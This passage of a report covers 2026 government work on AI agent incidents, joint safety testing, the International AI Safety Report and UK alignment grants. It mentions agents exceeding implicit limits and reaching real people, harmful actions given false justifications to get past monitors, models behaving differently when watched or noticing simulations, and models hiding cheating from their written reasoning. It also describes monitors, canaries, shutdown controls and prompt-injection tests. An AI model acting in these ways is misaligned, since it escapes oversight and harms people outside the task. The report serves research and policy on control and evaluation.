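The institute proposes to develop the practices with companies and others, drawing on three years of testing and on its work with partners such as CAISI. Formal technical standards could follow. The institute says it does not want to impose requirements on developers, and it has no power to do so. Trying controls before standardising them is sensible, because a new model can make last year's precautions inadequate. But it also gives developers a lot of influence over what counts as best practice, because only they can try a control on their newest models during training.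 Independent researchers could propose and criticise controls, but would need a developer's help to test them under those conditions.

The British government announced plans for firmer rules on the same day. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover identifying and reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. He also said that the institute, the NCSC and the government's digital department would develop ways to contain incidents involving agents. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and enforceable containment among ten gaps in the British approach.

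### The ten American practices

On 16 October three American agencies, NIST (through CAISI), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The NSA is responsible for electronic intelligence and protects national security systems, while CISA helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

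NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) introduces the term "SI control incident", using the administration's preferred name for AI. Such an incident occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, whether or not anyone outside is affected. A near miss is an event that stops short of this but presents a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its information is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system and may not involve hacking, as when an agent makes an unauthorised payment.

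The limits can be "explicit or implicit", so the July events in the UK AISI test would count as exceeding them. UK AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, but that limit was implicit in a test on a simulated network. An agent that follows an attacker's hidden instructions counts as instructed, and the agencies treat that as a different problem. It is less clear how to classify an agent that follows a message from another agent that has exceeded its own task.

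The first two practices cover preparation. Operators should give agents only the access their task requires, limit communication between agents, and route any necessary internet traffic through a monitored gateway, restricted if possible to a short list of approved addresses. They should assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. The agencies recommend that both people and AI systems test the controls, but that AI be used only where its actions outside the test could not harm a critical system. They also recommend that organisations hold drills and give outsiders a way to report incidents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that training or testing should start only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk.

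Operators have to define what each agent may do before a monitor can detect breaches. They can then place canaries (decoys that raise an alarm if an agent reaches them) in areas the agent should never enter. The monitors also need testing. UK AISI's later finding about false justifications supports this advice and suggests that the tests should include harmful actions accompanied by a convincing excuse.

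The agencies say operators should be able to shut agents down when something goes wrong, including when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it, because an agent could otherwise continue unobserved. Operators should also preserve the model and its environment as far as investigators need them for evidence. Ordinary logs may not be enough, because an AI system can behave differently when somebody tries to repeat the events.

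Recovery means checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agent. UK AISI similarly made its three changes before resuming its riskiest tests. The last three practices concern reporting to affected parties, the government and the public. Organisations must still meet any legal duty to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA, but sharing information on control incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA is voluntary. The agencies recommend telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

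Organisations following the practices still have to fill in some details. For instance, the agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity but list severity scores as an area for future work. Until a common scale exists, two organisations could give the same incident different scores.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls the document the most detailed federal guidance on securing the environments in which developers test models. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the one in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, which goes too far in calling the document the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of AI agents. CAISI had already published technical advice on agent hijacking in January 2025.

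### Where the American practices came from

Some of the preparation took place before the summer's incidents, at a workshop on AI incidents that NIST held on 14 May. NIST invited academics as well as developers, incident responders and officials. Neil Thompson of MIT gave the keynote, and other speakers came from Carnegie Mellon University, the AI Incident Database (which collects reports of harm from AI), and companies such as CrowdStrike and Amazon Web Services.

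Robert Saul of AWS argued in an abstract published by NIST (2026) that every phase of existing incident-response plans that follow SP 800-61, NIST's general guidance on cybersecurity incidents, needed rethinking for AI models and agents. The October practices build on the latest edition of that guidance. According to ExecutiveGov, they also draw on CAISI's experience of testing models securely and feedback from Task Group 8 of the NIST consortium.

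In the opening presentation in May, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed two categories of incident, attacks on AI systems and harm caused by their misuse or malfunction. Its working definition required incidents in the second category to cause harm, so the British incident, in which investigators found no resulting harm, might not have qualified. By October, NIST had dropped the harm requirement, and its definition requires only a significant breach of the operator's limits.

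The July incidents probably encouraged this change, because the biggest concern was what the agents had attempted. The May discussions or the task group's feedback may also have contributed, but no public document attributes the new definition to anyone.

Some of the workshop's concerns reappear in the practices. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants discussed how hard it is to reproduce an incident, and the agencies later recommended preserving models and environments. Participants also warned that agents may act faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk, and the agencies recommended enforcing limits automatically. These similarities are consistent with outside influence but don't prove it, since government security specialists could easily have reached the same conclusions after the summer's events.

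### What the agencies gave up for speed

NIST handled SP 800-61 more openly, inviting anyone to comment on the draft of the latest edition until 20 May 2024. It published the final text in April 2025, more than ten months after comments closed (NIST, 2025). The agencies issued the ten practices only five months after the workshop and eleven weeks after UK AISI discovered its incident.

There seems to have been no public comment round on the practices. Researchers could attend the workshop in May, but there was no draft to discuss then. Members of the task group could later respond to the agencies' work, but researchers outside the consortium had no comparable opportunity. The agencies do not appear to have published the group's comments or explained which ones they accepted. NIST published its report on the workshop after the practices, so outsiders could not use it beforehand to check what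 participants had recommended.

The agencies had good reason to hurry, because agents had already reached real people and organisations and developers were continuing to train more capable models. If the agencies had published a draft on 16 October and allowed the same 60 days as for the benchmark guideline, comments would have closed in mid-December, and the final text would have come later still. But they could have issued the practices immediately, without delaying developers, and invited comments on the next version, since the document is marked version 1.0 and already lists areas for future work.

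Public comments might have brought in people whom AI agents could harm. In the opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims exposed. The agencies do recommend coordinating with affected parties and giving them a way to report incidents. But the practices are voluntary, so a victim cannot rely on them to demand information or compensation.

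### Whether developers have committed to the practices

No developer appears to have publicly committed to the ten practices. Six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, 17 days before the practices came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, they agreed to monitor models during training and deployment, put an internal team in charge of the controls, have an outside party assess them, and report to a board committee. The accord overlaps with the practices on monitoring and external auditors, but it does not commit the companies to measures such as network restrictions or reporting near misses to the government. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish best practices, and they could adopt the agencies' text at those meetings.

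LaCasse reported on 4 December, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that signed the ten Dumfries House Principles in Britain. The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit that works on British-American relations, drafted the principles for a "human-centred approach" to AI. Although they also number ten, they are separate from both UK AISI's paper and the American practices, so signing them is not evidence that a company has adopted either.

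Outside researchers may find it easier to influence the next American guidance. NIST plans to update SP 800-61 for AI, possibly with a separate part on misuse and malfunction, and to set up a community of interest on AI incidents. If it publishes a draft of the update for comment, as it did for the last edition, researchers outside the consortium will be able to respond to the wording before it is final.

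## Joint testing and the International AI Safety Report

UK AISI and the American agencies published separate advice on AI agents within four days of each other in October 2026. Governments' institutes can work together on evaluation methods through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have tested models jointly and published shared advice. A different group, mostly academics, writes the International AI Safety Report, which summarises existing research for governments.

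### The network and its change of name

CAISI founded the network, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the network's work builds on a statement of intent on AI safety science from the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024.

By mid-2025 the British and American institutes had both dropped "safety" from their names. The head of the South Korean institute told Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members had also discussed renaming the network at a meeting in Canada, but some were opposed. In San Diego in December 2025, members agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), and Britain became its coordinator.

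The UK Government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The earlier British and American renamings are a more concrete explanation. According to NIST, the American government wants the network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The new name suits those aims too, because measurement can serve them as easily as it can serve safety.

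The network was already working mainly on measurement before it was renamed, so the new name marked a smaller change than it might seem. The type of output did change. Since July 2025, the members have published advice but apparently no further joint exercise. Only two members, UK AISI and CAISI, carried out the assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026.

### Ten languages and two chatbots

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led a pilot in November 2024, using Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. Singapore led a larger exercise in early 2025 with Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay,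 Mandarin and Telugu.

The institutes translated 699 existing test prompts into the nine other languages, in some cases only in part, producing more than 6,000 new versions. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its free testing software. A third language model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and people who knew the language checked its judgements. The published scores use the human judgement wherever the two disagreed.

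On average, one model responded acceptably 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which model had which score. The models did slightly worse in most other languages than in English, and the results in every language were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. The weakest area was jailbreaking, where at least one of the models gave acceptable responses only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

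The judge model disagreed with human annotators most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses) and Telugu (15%). It tended to accept answers that included a warning. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man, whose address was also given, could be used for a DNA test. The tested model mentioned legal and ethical considerations and then explained what the test would need. The judge model accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human annotator rejected it because it still helped the user.

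A well-translated prompt can still fail as a test if it doesn't fit local law. The Canadian institute assessed the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants living in Canada. One prompt was meant to get the models to infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so helping the user would have been legal.

### Agents that leak, defraud and hack

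The exercise on AI agents, published in July 2025, had the same participants. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the part on cybersecurity.

To test for fraud and leaks, two unnamed models were given 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The languages were the same as in the previous exercise, except that Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay. Some tasks were direct requests for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests, but a file or web page contained an attacker's instructions, or the agent had to notice a risk itself, such as a password hidden among posts it was supposed to publish. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

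The larger model passed 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, well below the rates for chatbots. The failures include both dangerous behaviour and incompetence, because an agent that could not use its tools to complete an innocent task was also marked as failing. In English, such breakdowns affected about 30% of the innocent tasks. The researchers recommend separate pass rates for each type of situation, which would partly solve this problem.

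The automatic judges did worse than they had with chatbots. One disagreed with people on 15 to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41%. How far such errors distort a score depends on their direction:

change in pass rate = (tasks wrongly passed − tasks wrongly failed) ÷ all tasks

If a judge wrongly passed 30 of the 156 tasks and wrongly failed 10, it would disagree with people on 26% of tasks but raise the pass rate by only 13 percentage points, because the 10 wrong fails would offset 10 of the wrong passes. In practice the judges were usually too lenient, so a fully automatic test would generally have made the agents look safer than they were. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human annotators.

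### How a setting changed a score

The cybersecurity part shows most clearly how much a result can depend on the tester. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models on two public sets of hacking exercises, Cybench and Intercode, and changed one condition at a time.

One of these conditions was temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. The model gives every possible next token a score, and temperature (T) determines how strongly the scores count:

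probability of a token = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) for all tokens

In a simplified case with only two possible tokens, scoring 2 and 0, the model picks the lower-scoring one about 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.55 and about 15% of the time at 1.15. An agent makes thousands of such choices in one task.

When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, one model's average score fell by about 39%. It tried more than twice as many different actions, but many were unproductive. The other model's score barely changed with temperature, probably because its settings already excluded unlikely tokens. Two laboratories using different temperatures could therefore accurately report quite different abilities for the first model on identical tasks. In the fraud and leak tasks, by contrast, South Korea varied the temperature for another model and found no significant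 effect on safety.

Faulty tasks also lowered scores. In one exercise, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automatic scan found that agents had tried to open missing, damaged or wrongly formatted files in about half the runs it covered. The researchers think such problems may have led them to underestimate the models.

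Neither model gained much from a budget above a million tokens. One of them used up its budget on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts but did no better when the testers doubled it, which was useful evidence that a model can reach a limit without failing because of it. Within months, however, newer models were making good use of far larger budgets in UK AISI's cyber tests. An evaluator who had adopted a million tokens as the standard limit would have badly underrated them.

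### Who designed the tests and who ran them

Outside researchers shaped these exercises mostly through benchmarks they had already published. All but ten of the fraud and leak tasks came from public collections such as AgentDojo, AgentHarm and ToolEmu. Both sets of hacking exercises also came from public collections. The institutes had to rewrite many of the tasks, because some came from chatbot tests and were only questions about how to do something harmful. The United States did not take part in the agent exercise, but the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

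Kenya wrote the ten new tasks, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of every member in the three exercises. In each exercise, the lead institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran at least some tests of their own in the agent exercise. Kenya and Canada have no documented model runs in any exercise. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks and supplied the scoring method.

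Adan and her co-authors, who work at Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and a research centre on AI security and access, argue that taking part in this way does not enable an institute to repeat a test or choose its own. They want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead part of an exercise. They give less weight to the fact that central testing keeps the settings the same, which the temperature result shows is important. But a second laboratory is the best check on the first, and Japan and Australia provided one in the multilingual exercise by independently running the tests in their own languages.

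It is also unclear whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models. Canada is rich and has a large AI research community, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A stronger argument for sharing control is that the judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belongs to the network, and the Kenyan one had no control over the scoring instruments.

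### What the members agreed in San Diego and Seoul

CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, alongside the research conference NeurIPS. Network members attended with representatives of industry and "other technical organizations". The network published the results in February 2026 as eight areas of consensus and a list of open questions. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out both.

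The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and check the quality of their results even when money is short. Evaluators should choose test conditions based on whether they want to measure a model's best performance or its ordinary behaviour. They should state how uncertain their results are, report each evaluation separately and make the main findings understandable to non-specialists. They should also consider different languages and cultures because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere, which fits what the multilingual exercise had found.

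In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul, alongside the ICML research conference. This time industry leaders and civil-society organisations attended, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). By then three institutes had published papers on questions left open in San Diego.

| Open question | Paper presented by July 2026 |
|---|---|
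| What should evaluators do first when resources are limited? | France: establish which decision the result will inform, then start with light tests |
| What should they publish? | Canada: as much as possible, but withhold dangerous datasets and details of jailbreaks |
| How should they test whole AI systems, as opposed to models? | Singapore: build realistic environments and combine automatic with human scoring |
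| Should every evaluation start from a theory of how harm would occur? | None |
| How flexible should report templates be? | None |

The papers give the views of individual institutes and do not settle the questions for the network. UK AISI's accounts of the two meetings do not name the outside participants or describe their proposals, so people who did not attend cannot tell whether a company or civil-society group changed a passage.

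The main result in Seoul was the network's first best-practice document, which builds on NIST AI 800-2. It is meant for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer) who run existing automated tests. It does not cover how to build a test or interpret the results. NAAIMES gives most space to capability elicitation, the process of adjusting instructions and settings until a model shows what it can do.

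In elicitation, testers risk tuning their settings to the same questions on which they later report a score. The document therefore advises splitting a benchmark into three parts: a handful of questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% for adjusting the settings, and 20 to 30% for the final result. The network calls these percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a very large benchmark needs a smaller share for adjustments. Holding questions back makes the final score less precise. If an evaluator keeps 50 of a benchmark's 200 questions for the end, a score of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for all 200. Evaluators with a small benchmark should usually accept this loss of precision to avoid reporting a score inflated by tuning.

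### How the International AI Safety Report is written

The joint exercises produce new measurements, but most of what governments need to know about AI is already scattered across thousands of papers. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned a scientific report to bring this research together. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

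Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the 2026 edition, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations, including the EU, the OECD and the United Nations, nominated members of an advisory panel. UK AISI provides the secretariat, which organises the process.

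The writers draft each chapter from published material, including journal articles, papers not yet peer reviewed, and documents from AI companies. They do no experiments of their own. Panel members, senior advisers and outside reviewers from universities, industry and civil society then comment on the drafts. The writers, led by the chair, have full discretion over the content, so a government can object to a sentence through its panel member but cannot remove it. By contrast, government delegations to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change approve its summary for policymakers line by line.

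This arrangement lets the writers finish faster and protects them from political bargaining. It also gives governments less reason to feel bound by the result. The United States backed the first edition, but Bengio confirmed that it had declined to back the second.

Where researchers disagree, the International AI Safety Report describes the disagreement and the evidence behind it, without taking a vote or averaging opinions. The 2026 edition, for example, explains that experts differ widely on how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. It also identifies gaps in the evidence on each subject. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably helps governments with opposing policies to support it but leaves ministers to work out what the evidence implies.

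A yearly report on AI is partly out of date by the time it is published. In the first edition, Bengio added a note about OpenAI's o3 model, whose test results came out after the writing had ended. The team then published two shorter updates, one on capabilities and risks in October 2025 and one on safeguards and risk management in November. The February 2026 edition still came out before Mythos Preview succeeded on UK AISI's simulated company network in April and before the incidents with AI agents that summer.

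Even a faster report could use only what somebody has published or disclosed. That excludes most of CAISI's tests of American models, which remain confidential. If a company finds a dangerous ability in an unreleased model and tells nobody, the report cannot cover it. Readers could then mistake a lack of public evidence for a lack of risk. The 2026 edition warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. The joint exercises support that warning, because some agents detected that they were in a simulation.

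Outside researchers face an unusually low barrier to contributing to the International AI Safety Report. Its writers can cite any relevant published work, so researchers need no contract, security clearance or access to a developer's models. A citation shows that the writers used a study, but not that any government acted on it.

### What governments have done with the results

Documented uses of the joint tests are mostly technical. Drawing on the multilingual exercise, the institutes used two judge models instead of one in the agent exercise and hid the judges' verdicts from the human annotators. Two recommendations from the exercises also appear in the 2026 best-practice document, which advises evaluators to check automatic judges against human judgments and to run each question several times. The influence of the members' own work is easier to trace. NIST says that the San Diego consensus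 reflects many of CAISI's existing efforts, including its draft guideline. No law or regulatory decision is known to rest on a score from a joint test, and none should, because most results come from a single run.

The network's agreements do not bind its members. CAISI hosted the meeting that called for transparent, repeatable evaluations, and within a year it had stopped publishing reports on models. This did not strictly breach the consensus, which covers how evaluators report their work and does not require them to publish every test, but the other members could not have done anything about a breach.

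The International AI Safety Report, or at least its first edition, appears more visibly in policy documents. Researchers who met in Singapore in 2025 used it as the basis for a shared list of research priorities, the Singapore Consensus. The expert group that advised California's governor on frontier AI also cited the first edition in its own June 2025 report. A few months later, the state passed SB 53, a transparency law for developers that followed the group's advice in several respects. However, the group drew on many sources, so the link between the International AI Safety Report and any particular clause is weak.

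## UK grants and open-source tools for outside researchers

The International AI Safety Report summarises existing research. UK AISI has funded some of this research since 2024 through grants to universities, non-profits and companies. It also gives away the software it uses to run many of its tests, so researchers without a grant can still build evaluations that the institute could use.

The largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which started on 30 July 2025 and funds research on how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced more than £15 million in backing. Researchers could get up to £1 million per project, a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and private investment if they wanted to start a business.

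### Applying to the Alignment Project

Researchers anywhere in the world could apply through a university, a non-profit or a company. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, so most doctoral students could join a team but not lead one. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that independent researchers would usually be paired with an organisation that would receive the money on their behalf. Universities and non-profits competed for grants, while companies might receive investment in exchange for equity.

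Proposals had to address either how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or how to design systems that don't attempt them. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* breaks these questions down into problems for particular disciplines, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The institute hoped to attract people who had never worked on AI, so an economist or a cognitive scientist could start from a problem in their own field.

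Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and timing, and 200 on the budget. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria, all of which a proposal had to meet:

- relevance to the programme's research priorities
- feasibility within the proposed time and budget
- innovation beyond small improvements to existing work
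- actionability, meaning concrete outputs and a plan for getting them used
- a team and resources likely to deliver the project

Institute staff called research sponsors reviewed the expressions of interest. Each shortlisted applicant then worked with a sponsor for three to four weeks on the methods, risks and detailed budget. The sponsor could comment on the full application before the applicant submitted it, but did not sit on the panel that assessed it. A selection board made the final decision.

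The grant conditions suit a university better than a small non-profit. The institute pays monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. An organisation without reserves could struggle to pay salaries while it waits. Recipients own what they develop but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. They typically have a monthly call with their sponsor and write a final report. Any limits on publication depend on the project and the funder, so researchers would do well to settle these before signing.

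### What the first round funded

Official sources confirm the figures reported for the first round. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that 101 applications reached the second stage and 60 received funding. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* adds that the 60 projects came from eight countries and that total funding had risen to more than £27 million.

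At most 7.5% of applicants won funding, compared with 59% of those shortlisted. If all the money went to the 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000. The fall from 42 countries to eight may reflect where experienced alignment researchers work. Success rates by country would help to check this, but the institute does not appear to have published them.

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency as possible, to reduce the risk that it deceives people or pursues hidden aims. The system also records where its information came from and how trustworthy it is. Readable reasoning is useful only if it reflects what the system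 is doing, and UK AISI's study of cheating found that models' written reasoning often left the cheating out.

The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on the rules and incentives around AI systems. They are studying how a system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time, and what happens when designers choose what the system remembers. Economists normally have to take people's memories as given, but a developer can make an AI system forget. For example, a system that cannot remember earlier tests might find it harder to recognise a new one.

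At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. Common optimisers produce capable models, but researchers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. Silverstein and Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, based on the physics of a body that moves without losing energy to friction. Its path follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can estimate in advance which kinds of solution it is likely to reach. The Stanford project will test whether this still works at a meaningful scale and whether it helps steer a model towards aligned behaviour.

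The institute's announcement describes plans for the 60 projects, and by late October 2026 its blog had no entry devoted to their results. It is early to expect many results, because UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly but 6 to 24 months for the programme as a whole. Some of the work announced in February 2026 could therefore continue into 2028.

### Who sets the priorities and chooses the winners

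UK AISI wrote the research agenda, and its own interests influenced it. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety, AISI acknowledged that some topics had more detail because its teams or collaborators had worked on them. It gave the example of debate, in which AI systems argue against each other so that a person can judge answers that would be hard to check alone. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute also said that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Applicants could propose other topics, but they had to persuade the institute's staff that these were relevant.

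The staff had most of their influence at the first stage, where around 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful applications failed. The panel independent of the sponsors saw only the 101 proposals that passed this stage. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first results. The 800 expressions of interest, at up to 1,200 words each, could total almost a million words, although some will have arrived early. Unsuccessful applicants received no individual feedback, so they could not tell whether a reviewer had misunderstood an unfamiliar idea.

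A seven-member advisory board guides the programme's research focus. Some members have ties to organisations with a direct interest in the results. Bengio's organisation, LawZero, received a grant. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, also sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* pointed out at the launch. Sydney Levine is a researcher at Google DeepMind. Alignment expertise is scarce, so a board without such ties would probably have lacked some of the best-qualified people.

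Under the institute's rules, reviewers consider conflicts of interest from the first stage onwards. The rules for applicants do not explain how, for instance whether an adviser must leave the room or whether the institute records the conflict. There is no evidence that Bengio took part in the decision on LawZero, and advisers who guide a programme's focus may have no role in selecting projects. The institute could settle such doubts with little effort by publishing the names of the board members who decided each grant and of those who withdrew.

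AI developers also help fund the programme. Anthropic and AWS belonged to the coalition from the start, along with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, British public research funders and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian AI Safety Institute joined in February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total.

OpenAI wants outsiders to pursue ideas that do not fit any one company's plans. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that developers are best placed to do work that needs their newest models and a lot of computing, but have no such advantage in much theoretical research. The company says its money did not influence the selection process and only allowed more of the already vetted projects to be funded. This is plausible, since it joined after reviewers had assessed the proposals. But the programme's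 rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, so a company that joins before a round begins could have more influence. There is no public record of which funders used their own criteria.

A developer unhappy with one of the institute's test results could now withhold its contribution to the grants as well as access to its next model. OpenAI's share is too small to give it control over the programme, and no example of such pressure has emerged. The Alignment Project also has the right to pass on its licence to research results, which could allow a funder to use an outside researcher's work without paying for it. Wide use by developers is part of the purpose of research meant to make models safer, though a start-up with the same idea might disagree.

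Other critics have focused on the size of the fund. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, called £27 million a "rounding error" compared with the sums going into AI development, and questioned how seriously the companies and the government took the programme. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the original £15 million as not especially large and the agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad. The theoretical emphasis matches the institute's aim of funding work that others neglect, and suits researchers without access to the newest models.

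Transformer calculated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety and also Transformer's main funder, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. The £27 million fund is about three times as large ($36 million at the exchange rate Transformer used), though its grants may run for up to two years. The British research agency ARIA has a larger programme, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million.

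### Why a second round did not open in 2026

In February 2026 both UK AISI and the government announced that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described the programme as closed and said the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expects to run other academic grant programmes, which it will announce on its grants page. It gave no reason for the change and no date or budget for the new programmes.

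A lack of money may be part of the explanation. The institute now says it awarded more than £27 million in the first round, the same amount that the whole coalition had provided by February. If that is right, little or nothing was left, and a second round would have depended on new contributions. This does not explain why the institute still expected to open a second round when it announced the awards.

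The change mostly affects researchers who planned to reapply. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals for a later round, and some may have delayed applying elsewhere. Academic grants might also not be open to the start-ups and other companies that were eligible in 2025.

### The earlier grants and the bounty

UK AISI ran two smaller programmes before the Alignment Project. The first, the Systemic Safety Grants, supported research on what happens when AI becomes part of hospitals, financial markets or energy grids. AISI worked on it with UK Research and Innovation, the UK's main public research funder. In *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants*, AISI promised around 20 exploratory grants, with a chance to bid later for larger ones. It announced 20 awards in April 2025, in *Strengthening AI Resilience*, but does not appear to have announced any of the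 larger grants.

The Challenge Fund was closer to the institute's own testing. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, applicants' research could be used in tests of real models and in technical advice on policy. The fund invited work on subjects such as cyberattacks, misuse and protecting models from manipulation. Grants Online's *New £5 Million Fund for Research on AI Security* puts the total at £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum award.

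| Programme | Opened | Who could apply | Award per project | Projects funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | October 2024 | UK-based researchers with a host organisation | Up to £200,000 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | Universities and non-profits worldwide | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not established |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | Universities, non-profits and companies worldwide | Usually £50,000 to £1 million | 60 |

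*First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, from Research Connect, states that applicants had to be based in the UK but that their teams could include foreign collaborators. The institute had dropped this restriction by the time of the Challenge Fund. It also encouraged applicants it had rejected from either of the smaller programmes to apply to the Alignment Project, which offered up to five times as much money.

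In November 2024 UK AISI offered a bounty for new evaluations of dangerous capabilities and for agent scaffolding. This was a more direct way to obtain outside work than a grant, because a bounty pays for something the institute can run rather than for research with an uncertain result. Its effect on official testing should therefore be the easiest to establish of any programme's, but the institute's blog has no later entry on the submissions it received or used.

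Canada separates grants from government testing more clearly than Britain does. CIFAR, a Toronto research charity, runs the Canadian AI Safety Institute's programme for independent researchers, while the National Research Council, a government body, leads projects on the government's own priorities. Canadian academics therefore apply for grants to an organisation that does not test models for the government. In Britain, the same institute tests models, writes the research agenda and helps applicants improve their proposals. This gives British grant holders closer contact with the people who might use their results, but makes it harder for them to pursue questions the institute considers unimportant.

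### Writing an evaluation in Inspect

Researchers can also contribute without applying for anything. In April 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, its software framework for evaluating language models, under an open-source licence that lets anyone use and change the code. An Inspect evaluation has three main parts. The dataset contains the tasks and usually the right answers, the solver determines how the model works on each task, and the scorer marks the result.

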